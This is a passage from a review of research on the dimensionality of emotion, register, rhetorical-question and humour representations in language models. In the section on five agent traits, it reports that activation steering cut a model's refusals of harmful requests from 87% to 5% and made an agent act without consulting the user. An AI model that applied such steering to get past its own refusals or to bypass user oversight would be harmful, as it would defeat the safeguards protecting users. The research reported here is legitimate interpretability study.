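| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The last three rows show each model's best layer, which favours them slightly, while the first two use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Sun and colleagues compared the components with the model's own ratings of the emotion words rather than with human ratings. Despite these differences, every study found a component that tracks valence.

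Arousal was much less stable. In Gemma-2-27B, the second component tracked it consistently only from layer 27 of 46 onwards. When Hollowell recalculated the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, close to what Sun and colleagues found with 27 emotions. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, although the correlation of 0.67 is almost exactly Claude's value.

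This instability may come more from principal component analysis than from arousal itself. In Gemma-2-27B, the second component explained 13.4% of the variance and the third 11.6%. When two components explain such similar shares, a small change in the vectors can rotate them or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation with arousal of only 0.41, but the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71, so the information was already present but spread across both components.

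Sun and colleagues raised the correlation for arousal from 0.54 to 0.87 by combining several components in a regression. Some of that gain is automatic, because they fitted and evaluated the regression on the same 27 emotions. Even with random ratings, an ordinary regression on ten components would explain 10/26 of the variance on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. They also used the resulting axes to predict human ratings of 44,728 words, which is a harder test. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low figure to the lack of context, since it is hard to tell from an isolated word how excited someone is.

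Their steering results are better evidence for an arousal axis. On scales from 1 to 5, pushing the hidden states towards high arousal raised the generated text's arousal score by 0.50 and barely changed its valence score, while pushing them towards low arousal lowered the arousal score by 0.16. But steering towards positive valence also raised arousal, by 0.49, almost as much as steering towards high arousal did.

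Van der Ben and colleagues also found that correlations with arousal depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 with Apertus's. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, so the difference was not simply due to each model representing its own stories best. They suggest that Gemma's stories contain clearer signs of arousal. Sampling error may also contribute, because with nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, the squared error of each average is about 133 times as large if the stories vary equally.

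### Words, stories and extraction choices

Emotion vectors may partly reflect the vocabulary of the stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with word embeddings. The average embedding of a story's words predicted which of twelve emotions the story depicted with 41% to 51% accuracy, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. This worked even though the writer was forbidden to name the emotion, because frightened and happy characters do different things, which the stories describe in different words.

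Hollowell ran a similar check on Gemma-2-27B by averaging the model's token vectors before the first layer. The first component of these averages correlated with valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, and "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 before the first layer to 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers seem to contribute more to arousal than to valence, though part of that increase could again come from components changing order. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple model of word meaning to produce a similar arrangement, and they treat it as a check on their vectors rather than a surprising result. The Tylenol example is harder to explain by vocabulary.

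Hollowell also tested the vectors on ordinary text. Emotions with similar vectors tended to score high on the same tokens, and the similarity of two vectors correlated at 0.91 with the correlation of their scores. Much of this correlation follows from algebra, so it is not strong confirmation. If the hidden states varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' scores would equal the vectors' cosine similarity.

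The highest-scoring tokens were often uninformative. For 52.6% of the emotion vectors, the top token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. The same was true for 66% of random directions, so the problem comes partly from looking at extreme scores in general. However, the passages around the emotion vectors' top tokens usually fit the emotion.

Details of the method can affect the measured relations between emotions more than the choice of model does. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) computed the cosines between 21 emotion vectors in each of twelve models and compared the resulting tables. Across five model families, the rank correlations between tables were 0.74 to 0.92. But for vectors taken while a model was writing stories, changes to details such as the number of prompts, the token position and the layer reduced the correlation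 to between 0.02 and 0.03, even within the same model. Low agreement between two studies therefore does not show that their models represent emotion differently. The comparison between families used the same passages and procedure for every model, so some of the high agreement may reflect the passages.

### Why two axes are not two dimensions

The first two components explained about 41% of the variance among the vectors in Claude and 40% in Gemma-2-27B, so more than half of the variance lay outside the plane they define.

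The three shares of variance that Hollowell reports for Gemma-2-27B (26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6%) also limit the effective rank. No later component can account for more than 11.6%, so reaching 95% of the variance takes at least seven components. By the same reasoning, the participation ratio is between about 6 and 10. These numbers apply to one layer. The first component's share was 43% at layer 10 and about 27% in layers 27 to 34, so the effective rank would also vary with depth.

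Even if two components held nearly all the variance, the others could still matter. Here are six emotions with invented average hidden states:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anger | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Sadness | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Joy | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pride | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Calm | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The squares in the three columns add up to 96, 12 and 4, so valence and arousal account for 96% of the variance, the 95% threshold rank is 2 and the participation ratio is 1.3. But fear and anger have the same position on the valence-arousal plane. If individual texts vary around their emotion's average in the same way for every emotion, a probe that uses only this plane can only guess between fear and anger. If the texts have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the third direction, a probe on that direction alone separates the two almost perfectly.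 Three dimensions are needed both to tell all six emotions apart and to remove every difference between their averages.

The choice of words also affects which components come first. If we add 20 near-synonyms of fear and 20 of anger to the list, with the same positions as the originals, the direction that separates fear from anger becomes the second component, with 18% of the variance. The component closest to arousal falls to third, with 6%. Real lists contain many near-synonyms. Sixteen fear words in Hollowell's study had such similar vectors that their 320 highest-scoring passages included only 72 different ones. An arousal component that appears with 171 words and disappears with 27 may therefore partly reflect the choice of words.

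In the real vectors, the plane may partly separate fear from anger. In Gemma-2-27B, "terrified" and "frightened" are at the negative end of the first component, while "outraged" and "indignant" are at the high end of the second. Fear and anger also formed separate groups when the researchers clustered the full vectors in both Claude and Gemma-2-27B. Dominance, the feeling of being in control, is a candidate for a third dimension because it could distinguish anger from fear. The 1977 study also rated dominance, but Hollowell leaves it for future work.

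In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish six emotions, including fear and anger. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one set of human-written texts was about 72% in late layers, and 81% when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion. Such a probe can use up to five dimensions. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) kept 50 dimensions for their emotion subspace. Probes in this subspace averaged 39% to 47% accuracy on human-written datasets in five languages. They chose 50 as a working size, not as an estimate of how many dimensions emotion needs. Hernandez and Andreas's search for the smallest sufficient projection would give such an estimate. Comparing the best two-dimensional probe with one restricted to valence and arousal would show whether these are the two most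 useful dimensions.

If arousal were only the strength of a feeling, it would be high at both ends of the valence scale, and the valence-arousal plane would contain only one quantity, laid out along a curve. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Hollowell, Choi and Weber, 2026) found such a curve, but the effect was small. In Gemma-2-27B, distance from neutral valence had a correlation of only 0.24 with the second component, so arousal seems to be mostly a separate quantity.

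Sun and colleagues describe the emotions as lying on a circle, which would make the plane a single feature that does not split into two independent scales. They measure this by dividing the average distance from the circle's centre by the standard deviation of the distances. This ratio was 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8, so there is some evidence for a ring in Llama but little in the larger Qwen model.

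### Five traits and one agency axis

Steering along a direction found for one property can change others. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards low arousal, its refusal rate on one set of requests rose from 20% to 86%. Steering towards high arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, while random directions had little effect. The researchers suggest that words typical of refusing, such as "sorry", are in a different part of the plane from words typical of agreeing, so steering makes one group more likely than the other.

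Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a more general overlap among five traits of an AI agent based on the Qwen 3.5 model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, with one prompt meant to bring out a lot of the trait and the other a little. Yap then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and used the autoencoder's feature directions to convert the probe's weights into a steering vector.

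Yap then gave the model 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector at twice its original length, the average number of questions per task fell from 1.04 to 0.12, and the average number of other tool calls per task rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

The table shows how each vector changed the measures of all five traits when applied at the same multiple of its length. The numbers are differences from the unsteered model, in standard deviations.

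| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

Every vector raised autonomy and lowered deference, and none had its largest effect on its own trait alone. Yap concludes that all five mainly change one tendency, acting independently instead of deferring to the user.

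The measures produce part of this pattern. A task counted as autonomous if the model asked no questions and as deferential if it asked any, so the first and last rows are opposites by definition. A task in which the model used no tools also counted as autonomous. Scaled to five times its length, the autonomy vector stopped all tool use, which these measures would record as perfect autonomy.

Yap argues that the tool-use and risk measures are independent of the others. But the risk measure is the share of tool calls that run code or write files, and that share rises when the model asks fewer questions and its other calls stay the same. Two vectors also had the opposite of their intended effect: the persistence vector made the model less persistent, and the deference vector made it less deferential. The deference prompts were about following instructions literally and not challenging them,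 which is quite different from asking questions, so the vector may have worked as intended while the measure captured something else.

Shared training contrasts could be another explanation. If all the high-trait prompts described a more active assistant, the five vectors would have a common part and therefore positive cosines, like concept vectors that share a neutral class. The largest cosine was only 0.086. However, Yap acknowledges that cosines between vectors from different layers are hard to interpret, and only the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer. Their cosine was −0.065, which makes a large common part unlikely for that pair.

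The agency axis could still be a single direction in the hidden states, although Yap infers from the low cosines that it is not. Even cosines of exactly zero would not rule this out, because five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same direction. If the model's choice between asking and acting depended only on that direction, all five vectors would change the choice equally, and the intervention dimension would be 1.

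A shared side effect of strong steering is at least as plausible an explanation. The unsteered model mostly asks questions, so anything that disturbs its usual behaviour will probably make it ask fewer. Yap reports that the tool-use vector, scaled up by a factor of three, had a norm 12.8 times the root-mean-square norm of the hidden states. All 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, and none used a random direction for comparison. The risk vector looks most like a pure disturbance, because Yap describes it as suppressing questions without replacing them with other actions, even though its probe was as accurate as the one for tool use.

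Disturbance alone does not explain all the results, because the vectors changed the model's behaviour in different ways, even though they all made it ask fewer questions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, whereas with the tool-use vector at its most effective strength, 88% were web searches. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length, and leaving out tasks in which the model used no tools, would show how much of the common axis remains.

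## Register, politeness and rhetorical questions

A direction found for emotion may partly track emotional vocabulary. This problem is greater for register and politeness, because they often involve typical words, such as "please" or slang. Researchers have looked for rhetorical questions, informal language and honorifics in hidden states, but their figures do not measure how many dimensions each property takes up. There seem to be no figures at all for politeness, indirect requests or irony.

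### What is in the words and what needs context

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal or casual wording. Politeness is wording that protects the listener's feelings or freedom to say no. Honorifics are grammatical forms that express respect or social distance. A rhetorical question makes a point instead of asking for information. The sentences in each pair below differ, as far as possible, only in the named property.

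| Property | Pair | Cue in the words | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | "The children were exhausted." / "The kids were wiped out." | "kids", "wiped out" | Whether "fire" means flames or "excellent" |
| Politeness | "Send me the file." / "Please send me the file." | "Please" | Whether "please" is courteous or impatient |
| Honorifics | *Sensei ga kita.* / *Sensei ga irasshatta.* (both "The teacher came.") | The respectful verb | Whether the speaker owes the teacher respect |
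| Rhetorical question | "The concert was awful. Who would pay £90 for that?" / "I'm selling my concert ticket. Who would pay £90 for that?" | None, because the question is identical | Whether the speaker wants an answer |

Korean expresses much of its honorific system in the words themselves. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, language models that judged the speech level of Korean sentences agreed with people 69% of the time on average. Adding a simple rule that checks word endings raised agreement to 94%. A probe for speech level could therefore succeed by detecting endings, without any information about who is speaking to whom.

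### Rhetorical questions from Twitter and Reddit

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two sets of questions that annotators had labelled as rhetorical or informational (*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*). The first set has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 47% of them rhetorical, each with the tweet before it. The second has 971 questions from Reddit, 63% of them rhetorical, each within its paragraph.

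The researchers took the last token's hidden state at each layer of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They reduced each dataset's hidden states to the first 64 principal components, then computed the mean difference and trained two kinds of linear probe. They chose 64 to reduce noise and stabilise the comparisons, not to estimate how many dimensions rhetorical questions need. Each probe still uses a single direction. The reduction changed the AUC of the mean difference by less than one percentage point, but the researchers did not report this check for the trained probes, which may rely more on low-variance directions.

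The trained probes reached AUCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 within the Twitter dataset and 0.8 to 0.85 within the Reddit dataset. Directions from one dataset reached AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 when applied to the other.

However, the directions from the two datasets often ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues compared the top fifth of each ranking using the Jaccard index, the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The index was often below 0.2, which means that less than a third of the questions in each group were also in the other. If the rankings were random, the groups would share about a fifth of their questions, for an index of about 0.11.

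### Why several cues could explain this

Two directions can both detect rhetorical questions yet disagree on individual questions. Suppose rhetorical questions tend to have two independent cues, an answer supplied by the writer and an exclamatory tone. Half the questions are rhetorical, and they average one standard deviation higher than the others on each cue. One probe uses only the first cue, and the other uses only the second.

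The two probes have perpendicular directions, but each has an AUC of 0.76. The sets made up of the fifth of questions that each probe scores highest have a Jaccard index of 0.16, because a question with a strong first cue need not have a strong second one. A probe that adds the two cues has an AUC of 0.84. These numbers are close to those of Yao and colleagues, who conclude that models encode rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues.

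But two probes that detect the same cue could produce exactly the same AUCs and overlap if each added the right amount of its own random error to the scores. The Reddit probes had only 384 training examples, so their errors may be large. Even within one dataset, the top fifths for the mean difference and the trained probes had a Jaccard index of only about 0.25.

The cosine between the two datasets' directions was also low, about 0.2 to 0.4. This may be partly because each direction had to lie within its own dataset's 64 components, and the two sets of components only partly overlap.

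The highest-ranked questions are better evidence that the two directions pick up different cues. The researchers ranked all the Reddit paragraphs along each mean-difference direction, Reddit and Twitter, at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The top three on the Reddit direction were arguments in which the writer asks a question and then answers it. They ranked 15th, 108th and 240th on the Twitter direction. The top three on the Twitter direction were legal advice that ends in a joke, a surprised "Wait, what?" and a set of questions about visitation rights that annotators had labelled as informational. All three ranked below 140th on the Reddit direction.

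The top 1% of paragraphs averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that the Reddit direction responds more to extended argument. But both figures are far above the overall average of 58.5, so both directions may also partly track paragraph length.

The two rankings agreed more about the least rhetorical questions, with a Jaccard index of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the bottom fifths. The researchers take this to mean that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. On Reddit, the unequal class sizes could explain the greater agreement at the bottom. If two probes separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, the index would be 0.19 for the top fifths and 0.37 for the bottom fifths. On Twitter, where rhetorical questions are the smaller class, the same calculation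 gives slightly more agreement at the top.

Splitting each dataset in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise. The study's steering test cannot determine this because the vector it used, the Twitter mean difference, could combine several cues. Adding that vector to Qwen3-32B made its follow-up questions more rhetorical, up to about 7 on a ten-point scale.

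### Informal language in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected 8,621 uses of English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" for flames or for an excellent film. Using such words made it harder for a method to succeed just by spotting slang words. They encoded the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-IT at these words with a sparse autoencoder of 131,072 features. They scored each feature by the share of slang tokens that activated it minus the share of literal tokens that did. One feature was active on 59.9% of English slang tokens and 7.8% of literal ones, giving a score of 0.52.

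The researchers listed the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But 210 features at layer 20 were on only one language's list. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also reports separate English-specific features for conversational and formal writing in a small Llama model.

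The number of shared features is not a number of dimensions, and it depends on the length of the lists. Lists of 20 or 500 features would probably give a different number. The ten directions at layer 20 have an average cosine of 0.152, which makes them a loose cluster, far from a single shared direction. If every pair had this cosine, the participation ratio would be 8.3, and unequal cosines with the same average would lower it. Kialy and colleagues describe the features as a coherent subspace because their average cosine with each other is 7.8 times the typical size of their cosines with random features.

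For steering, the researchers averaged the ten directions into one vector. They had the model complete 20 sentences in each of nine languages at six steering strengths, from strongly formal to strongly informal. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the completions, and people also rated 30 completions in each of four languages. A negative correlation in the table means that stronger informal steering led to less formal text.

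| Language | Used to find the features | Correlation of steering strength and formality | Correlation of the judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | No | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | No | −0.51 | Not measured |
| Thai | No | −0.50 | Not measured |
| Amharic | No | −0.44 | Not measured |
| Hindi | No | −0.43 | Not measured |
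| Georgian | No | −0.33 | Not measured |

Steering from one extreme to the other lowered the average formality in the six new languages from 0.55 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors made from random features had almost no effect in English and German, even at high strengths. About 90% of the completions stayed in the right language, and most of the others switched to English. The transfer is therefore convincing for German but less certain for the other five languages, where nobody checked the judge's ratings against people's.

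It is also unclear whether the shared features represent register itself. Many of the slang uses express a strong opinion. For example, the Hebrew word for "fire" is used to mean "awesome", and the Russian word for "gun" is used to mean "banger". The features could therefore partly track enthusiasm, which tends to make writing less formal. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in emotion and topic. Testing the features on formal praise and on casual but unemotional sentences would help separate register from enthusiasm.

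### Four tones in at most three dimensions

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring an effective rank for register, in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained tones. For each event and tone, they subtracted the hidden state of the negative version from that of the positive one. They then removed the sentiment direction common to all the differences, averaged what was left for each tone, and centred the four averages.

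After centring, the four tone vectors have a rank of at most 3. In a typical layer of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the first singular direction accounted for 76% to 82% of the sum of squared singular values, and the first two together accounted for 92% to 95%. If all four tones had been equally different from one another, these shares would have been 33% and 67%. The threshold rank is 2 at 90% and 3, the maximum, at 95%. The participation ratio is about 1.5 to 1.7.

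These numbers describe how tone changes the representation of sentiment, not tone itself, because subtracting a formal negative sentence from a formal positive one cancels most of what makes both formal. The change is real, since removing its three dimensions reduced the researchers' measures of tone in the sentiment differences for new events to 46–54% of their original values, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

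To steer tone, Du and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each tone, subtracted the average of all four tones, and removed the sentiment direction. In Llama, adding the resulting direction produced text that GPT-4o judged closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons with unsteered text and control directions. The direction for formal against casual tone also correctly ordered 18 of 20 sentence pairs written by a human. The singular values of the four tone vectors would measure the rank of tone more directly, but the researchers did not report them.

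### Honorifics and unstated subjects in Japanese

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested four pragmatic properties of Japanese in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinySwallow. In addition to honorifics, they are:

- implicit subjects, where the reader has to work out who is acting because Japanese often omits the subject
- in-group reference, as in the choice between *kureru* ("give" to the speaker or someone close to the speaker) and *ageru* ("give" to others)
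- indirect refusal, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little")

Each property has 56 items. Each item has two scenarios, meant to differ only in that property, and two continuations, one appropriate and one not. For honorifics, the listener might be a client's senior manager in one scenario and a friend in the other. Braun trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to tell the two scenarios apart, and measured how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario.

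| Property | Probe accuracy, best layer | Random direction, best layer | Items where the preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Implicit subjects | 48% | 52% | 77% |
| In-group reference | 38% | 54% | 79% |
| Indirect refusal | 95% | 57% | 43% |

The 96% for honorifics is the clearest positive result, though it comes from at most a few dozen test prompts. When Braun instead probed the last token of the continuation, accuracy reached 100% by layer 3, because the polite and plain forms contain different words.

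Braun suggests that the model works out implicit subjects and in-group reference while generating the answer, so a probe on the prompt finds nothing. The way Braun split the data could also explain the low scores. If one scenario of an item is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the most similar training example has the opposite label, which can push accuracy below 50%. Braun does not mention keeping the two scenarios together.

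The last column of the table is not reliable, because it conflicts with the study's other results. For indirect refusal, the model preferred the appropriate continuation in none of the 56 items in one scenario and in one of the 56 in the other. Its preference therefore changed between scenarios in one item if the same continuation is appropriate in both, or in 55 items if the appropriate continuation differs. The reported 43% would be 24 items, which matches neither count. The 93% for honorifics is also impossible under either reading. Braun attributes the mismatch between probe and behaviour for refusal to flaws in the items, such as differences in length, but the calculation needs checking first.

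In this study, Braun measured only the probe accuracies and the model's preferences. Braun also plans to steer the model using mean differences, swap hidden states between scenarios, test an 8-billion-parameter model and add matching English items. The study therefore does not yet show whether Japanese and English share any of these representations, or whether changing them would alter the model's behaviour.

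### Politeness, indirect requests and sarcasm

No study seems to have measured a dimension for politeness. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which reduces imposition through hedging and indirectness. They found that models overuse negative politeness, even where people would build rapport. This result concerns only what the models write, but it suggests computing separate mean differences for compliments and for hedges, then checking whether they point the same way after correcting for noise. A single probe for polite against impolite text would not show whether the two directions differ.

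*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) steers models towards empathy and politeness. It notes that a fixed vector can make a reply more polite but cannot determine whether politeness is appropriate, which depends on the earlier conversation.

No one has measured how many dimensions models use to represent indirect requests either. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) grades requests in four levels, from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". A probe could detect the second level from the words "can you", but the last level contains no word that marks it as a request. Averaging the hidden states at each level would show whether directness lies along a line or a curve.

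Existing studies of indirect requests test only behaviour. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), indirect phrasing made email agents perform worse in all six combinations of model and system, and the drop was statistically significant in five. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) attributes models' difficulty with indirect requests to their reliance on literal meaning. Neither result shows whether the hidden states lack information about the intended meaning or the models fail to use it.

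Gao and colleagues' linear probe for sarcasm was accurate, but its dimension is 1 by construction. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types and tests how well models recognise and produce them. A linear probe for these types could use up to six dimensions. Finding that fewer were enough would be informative, but nobody seems to have tested this or measured the dimension of irony more broadly.

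### What the studies counted

The numbers for these properties cannot be ranked from simple to complex, because each comes from a different method.

| Property | What researchers counted | Number | What limits or fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical questions | Principal components kept before probing | 64 | The researchers' choice |
| Informal register | Autoencoder features shared by three languages | 9 or 10 | The cut-off at 100 features per language |
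| Tone | Threshold rank of tone's effect on sentiment | 2 at 90%, 3 at 95% | A maximum of 3 for four tones |
| Honorifics, sarcasm | Directions in a yes/no probe | 1 | Algebra |
| Politeness, indirect requests, irony | Nothing | None | No measurement |

The steering experiments don't fill this gap, because each adds only one vector at a time. The direction used for steering may also differ from the one a probe finds, as Sadeghi and Becker showed for truthfulness and sentiment. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) takes the leading $k$ directions from a set of refusal contrasts and steers with the whole subspace. Researchers could do the same for register, but four tones are too few to show much. With twenty tones, the highest possible rank would be 19, so a rank of 2 or 3 would reflect the model rather than the number of tones.

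## What a small number of dimensions implies

Even if a careful experiment found that a language model represents humour in two dimensions, that result alone would not show that the model has an abstract concept of humour, that it works out in two dimensions whether a text is funny, or that it understands humour as people do. Nor would it show that we could reliably monitor or steer humour along those two dimensions.

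### Why predicting text could produce a compact summary

Training a model to predict text rewards it for representing that a passage is a joke, because a joke changes what is likely to come next. For example, after one pun, another pun is more likely and a list of references is less likely.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, developed this argument for the case of truth. Their premise is that false statements tend to appear together. In 2,913 annotated news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

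They trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second attribute better if it first checks whether the first one is correct. With very many possible attributes, the average gain in bits is

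$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

Learning whether a sequence is true provides 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even 0.08 bits was enough for a one-layer model to learn to represent truth. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe could detect truth in its hidden states after about 7,500. When every training sequence was true, this representation never appeared.

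Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, behaves as we would expect if the premise is true. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

The same argument would apply to jokes if jokes cluster, as they do on joke websites. But true and false sequences in the toy data use the same words, so the model can tell them apart only by using the facts, whereas jokes have typical wordings. If a familiar template already predicts what follows, learning anything more abstract reduces the training loss much less. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

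Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a more general account. They assume that hidden concepts generate both the text so far, $x$, and the next token. Under three conditions, they prove that the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token is approximately

$$h(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b,$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept, given the text, and $A$ and $b$ are a fixed matrix and vector.

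For a yes/no concept such as "this is a joke", the list has two entries, $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$. They are (−0.01, −4.6) for a near-certain joke with $p = 0.99$, (−4.6, −0.01) for a near-certain non-joke, and (−0.7, −0.7) for a text that is equally likely to be either. These three points do not lie on a line. Under the theorem, a yes/no concept can therefore take up two dimensions, even though a probe can read it from one, the difference between the two entries. A researcher who used only clear-cut examples would see two clusters and could miss the second dimension.

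The first condition, that the vectors for different next tokens point in enough different directions, is mild. The second is that the text almost determines the value of every concept, which is doubtful for deadpan satire. The approximation is therefore least dependable for the borderline texts that would reveal the second dimension. The third is that any two next tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. "Haha" makes a joke far more likely than "invoice" does, though Liu and colleagues consider this condition natural because most tokens bear on only a few concepts.

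Neither account settles why models form linear summaries. Most long texts occur only once in the training data, with a single next token. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) points out that neural collapse theory predicts that long training on such data pushes the representations of different labels equally far apart, erasing similarities in meaning, yet real models learn those similarities. In small artificial languages, the meaningful arrangement appeared only temporarily during training. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that linear encodings of relations between things form when the training data often mention those things together, but not when they rarely do. A model could therefore have a compact summary for puns and none for a rarer kind of joke.

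### An abstract concept or a sum of cues

A single direction separates puns, satirical headlines and deadpan remarks from serious text, even though the jokes may share hardly any words. The argument for an abstract concept of humour is that a model detecting only surface cues would need a separate direction for each kind of joke, so the single direction must track what they have in common.

A linear probe can add up any number of cues along one direction, as the earlier probe did for twenty kinds of humour. Separate cues therefore don't necessarily need separate directions, and we should expect a low count whether or not the model relies on separate cues.

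A better argument uses texts in which the cues and the property disagree. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, but only the first makes sense. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors from the mean differences between models' representations of plausible and absurd sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors identified the absurd sentence in a pair at least as well as the models' sentence probabilities did, and often much better. This was true even for pairs designed to mislead, such as the teacher and laptop sentences. The vectors came from a different kind of absurdity, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", so they were not specific to one kind of error.

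In smaller models, the vectors did worse than sentence probabilities at separating ordinary sentences from absurd ones. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that no single direction in these models covers both kinds of absurdity. The two kinds may instead share a direction that the vector missed because it was computed from only one of them.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much misleading wording lowers a probe's accuracy. They trained linear probes to predict three yes/no properties of a user's request: whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or reasoning, and whether it would change anything in the world. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes predicted all three correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary test requests.

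The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, while classifiers that used only the text reached 36% to 39%. The models' hidden states therefore contain more than the cues available to those classifiers, but the probes had also relied on cues that failed on these requests.

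Passing such a test doesn't show which abstract property the direction tracks. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the 171 emotion vectors found in Claude may track situations instead of emotions. The stories used to derive the "desperate" vector describe people who have run out of options, so the vector could represent that situation instead of desperation. Similarly, a humour direction could track playfulness or friendliness. To tell these apart, a researcher would need playful texts without jokes and hostile texts with jokes.

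### A small summary of a large computation

The evidence that a computation is low-dimensional comes from interventions. If changing a few dimensions changes the answer, the model seems to compute the answer in those dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example from Anthropic's Claude models. The model answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping its vector for "spider" with its vector for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

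This is good evidence that later layers read the animal from a small part of the hidden state, but it does not show how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider". A few dimensions can hold the result of a complicated computation, just as a thermometer's single reading depends on the motion of an enormous number of molecules.

Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model makes the difference exact. In a version with 20 subjects and 20 attributes, each has its own directions and the hidden state has 83 dimensions. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$. When the model has read $x$ and then attribute $y$, its attention layer adds, with all weights set to 1 for simplicity,

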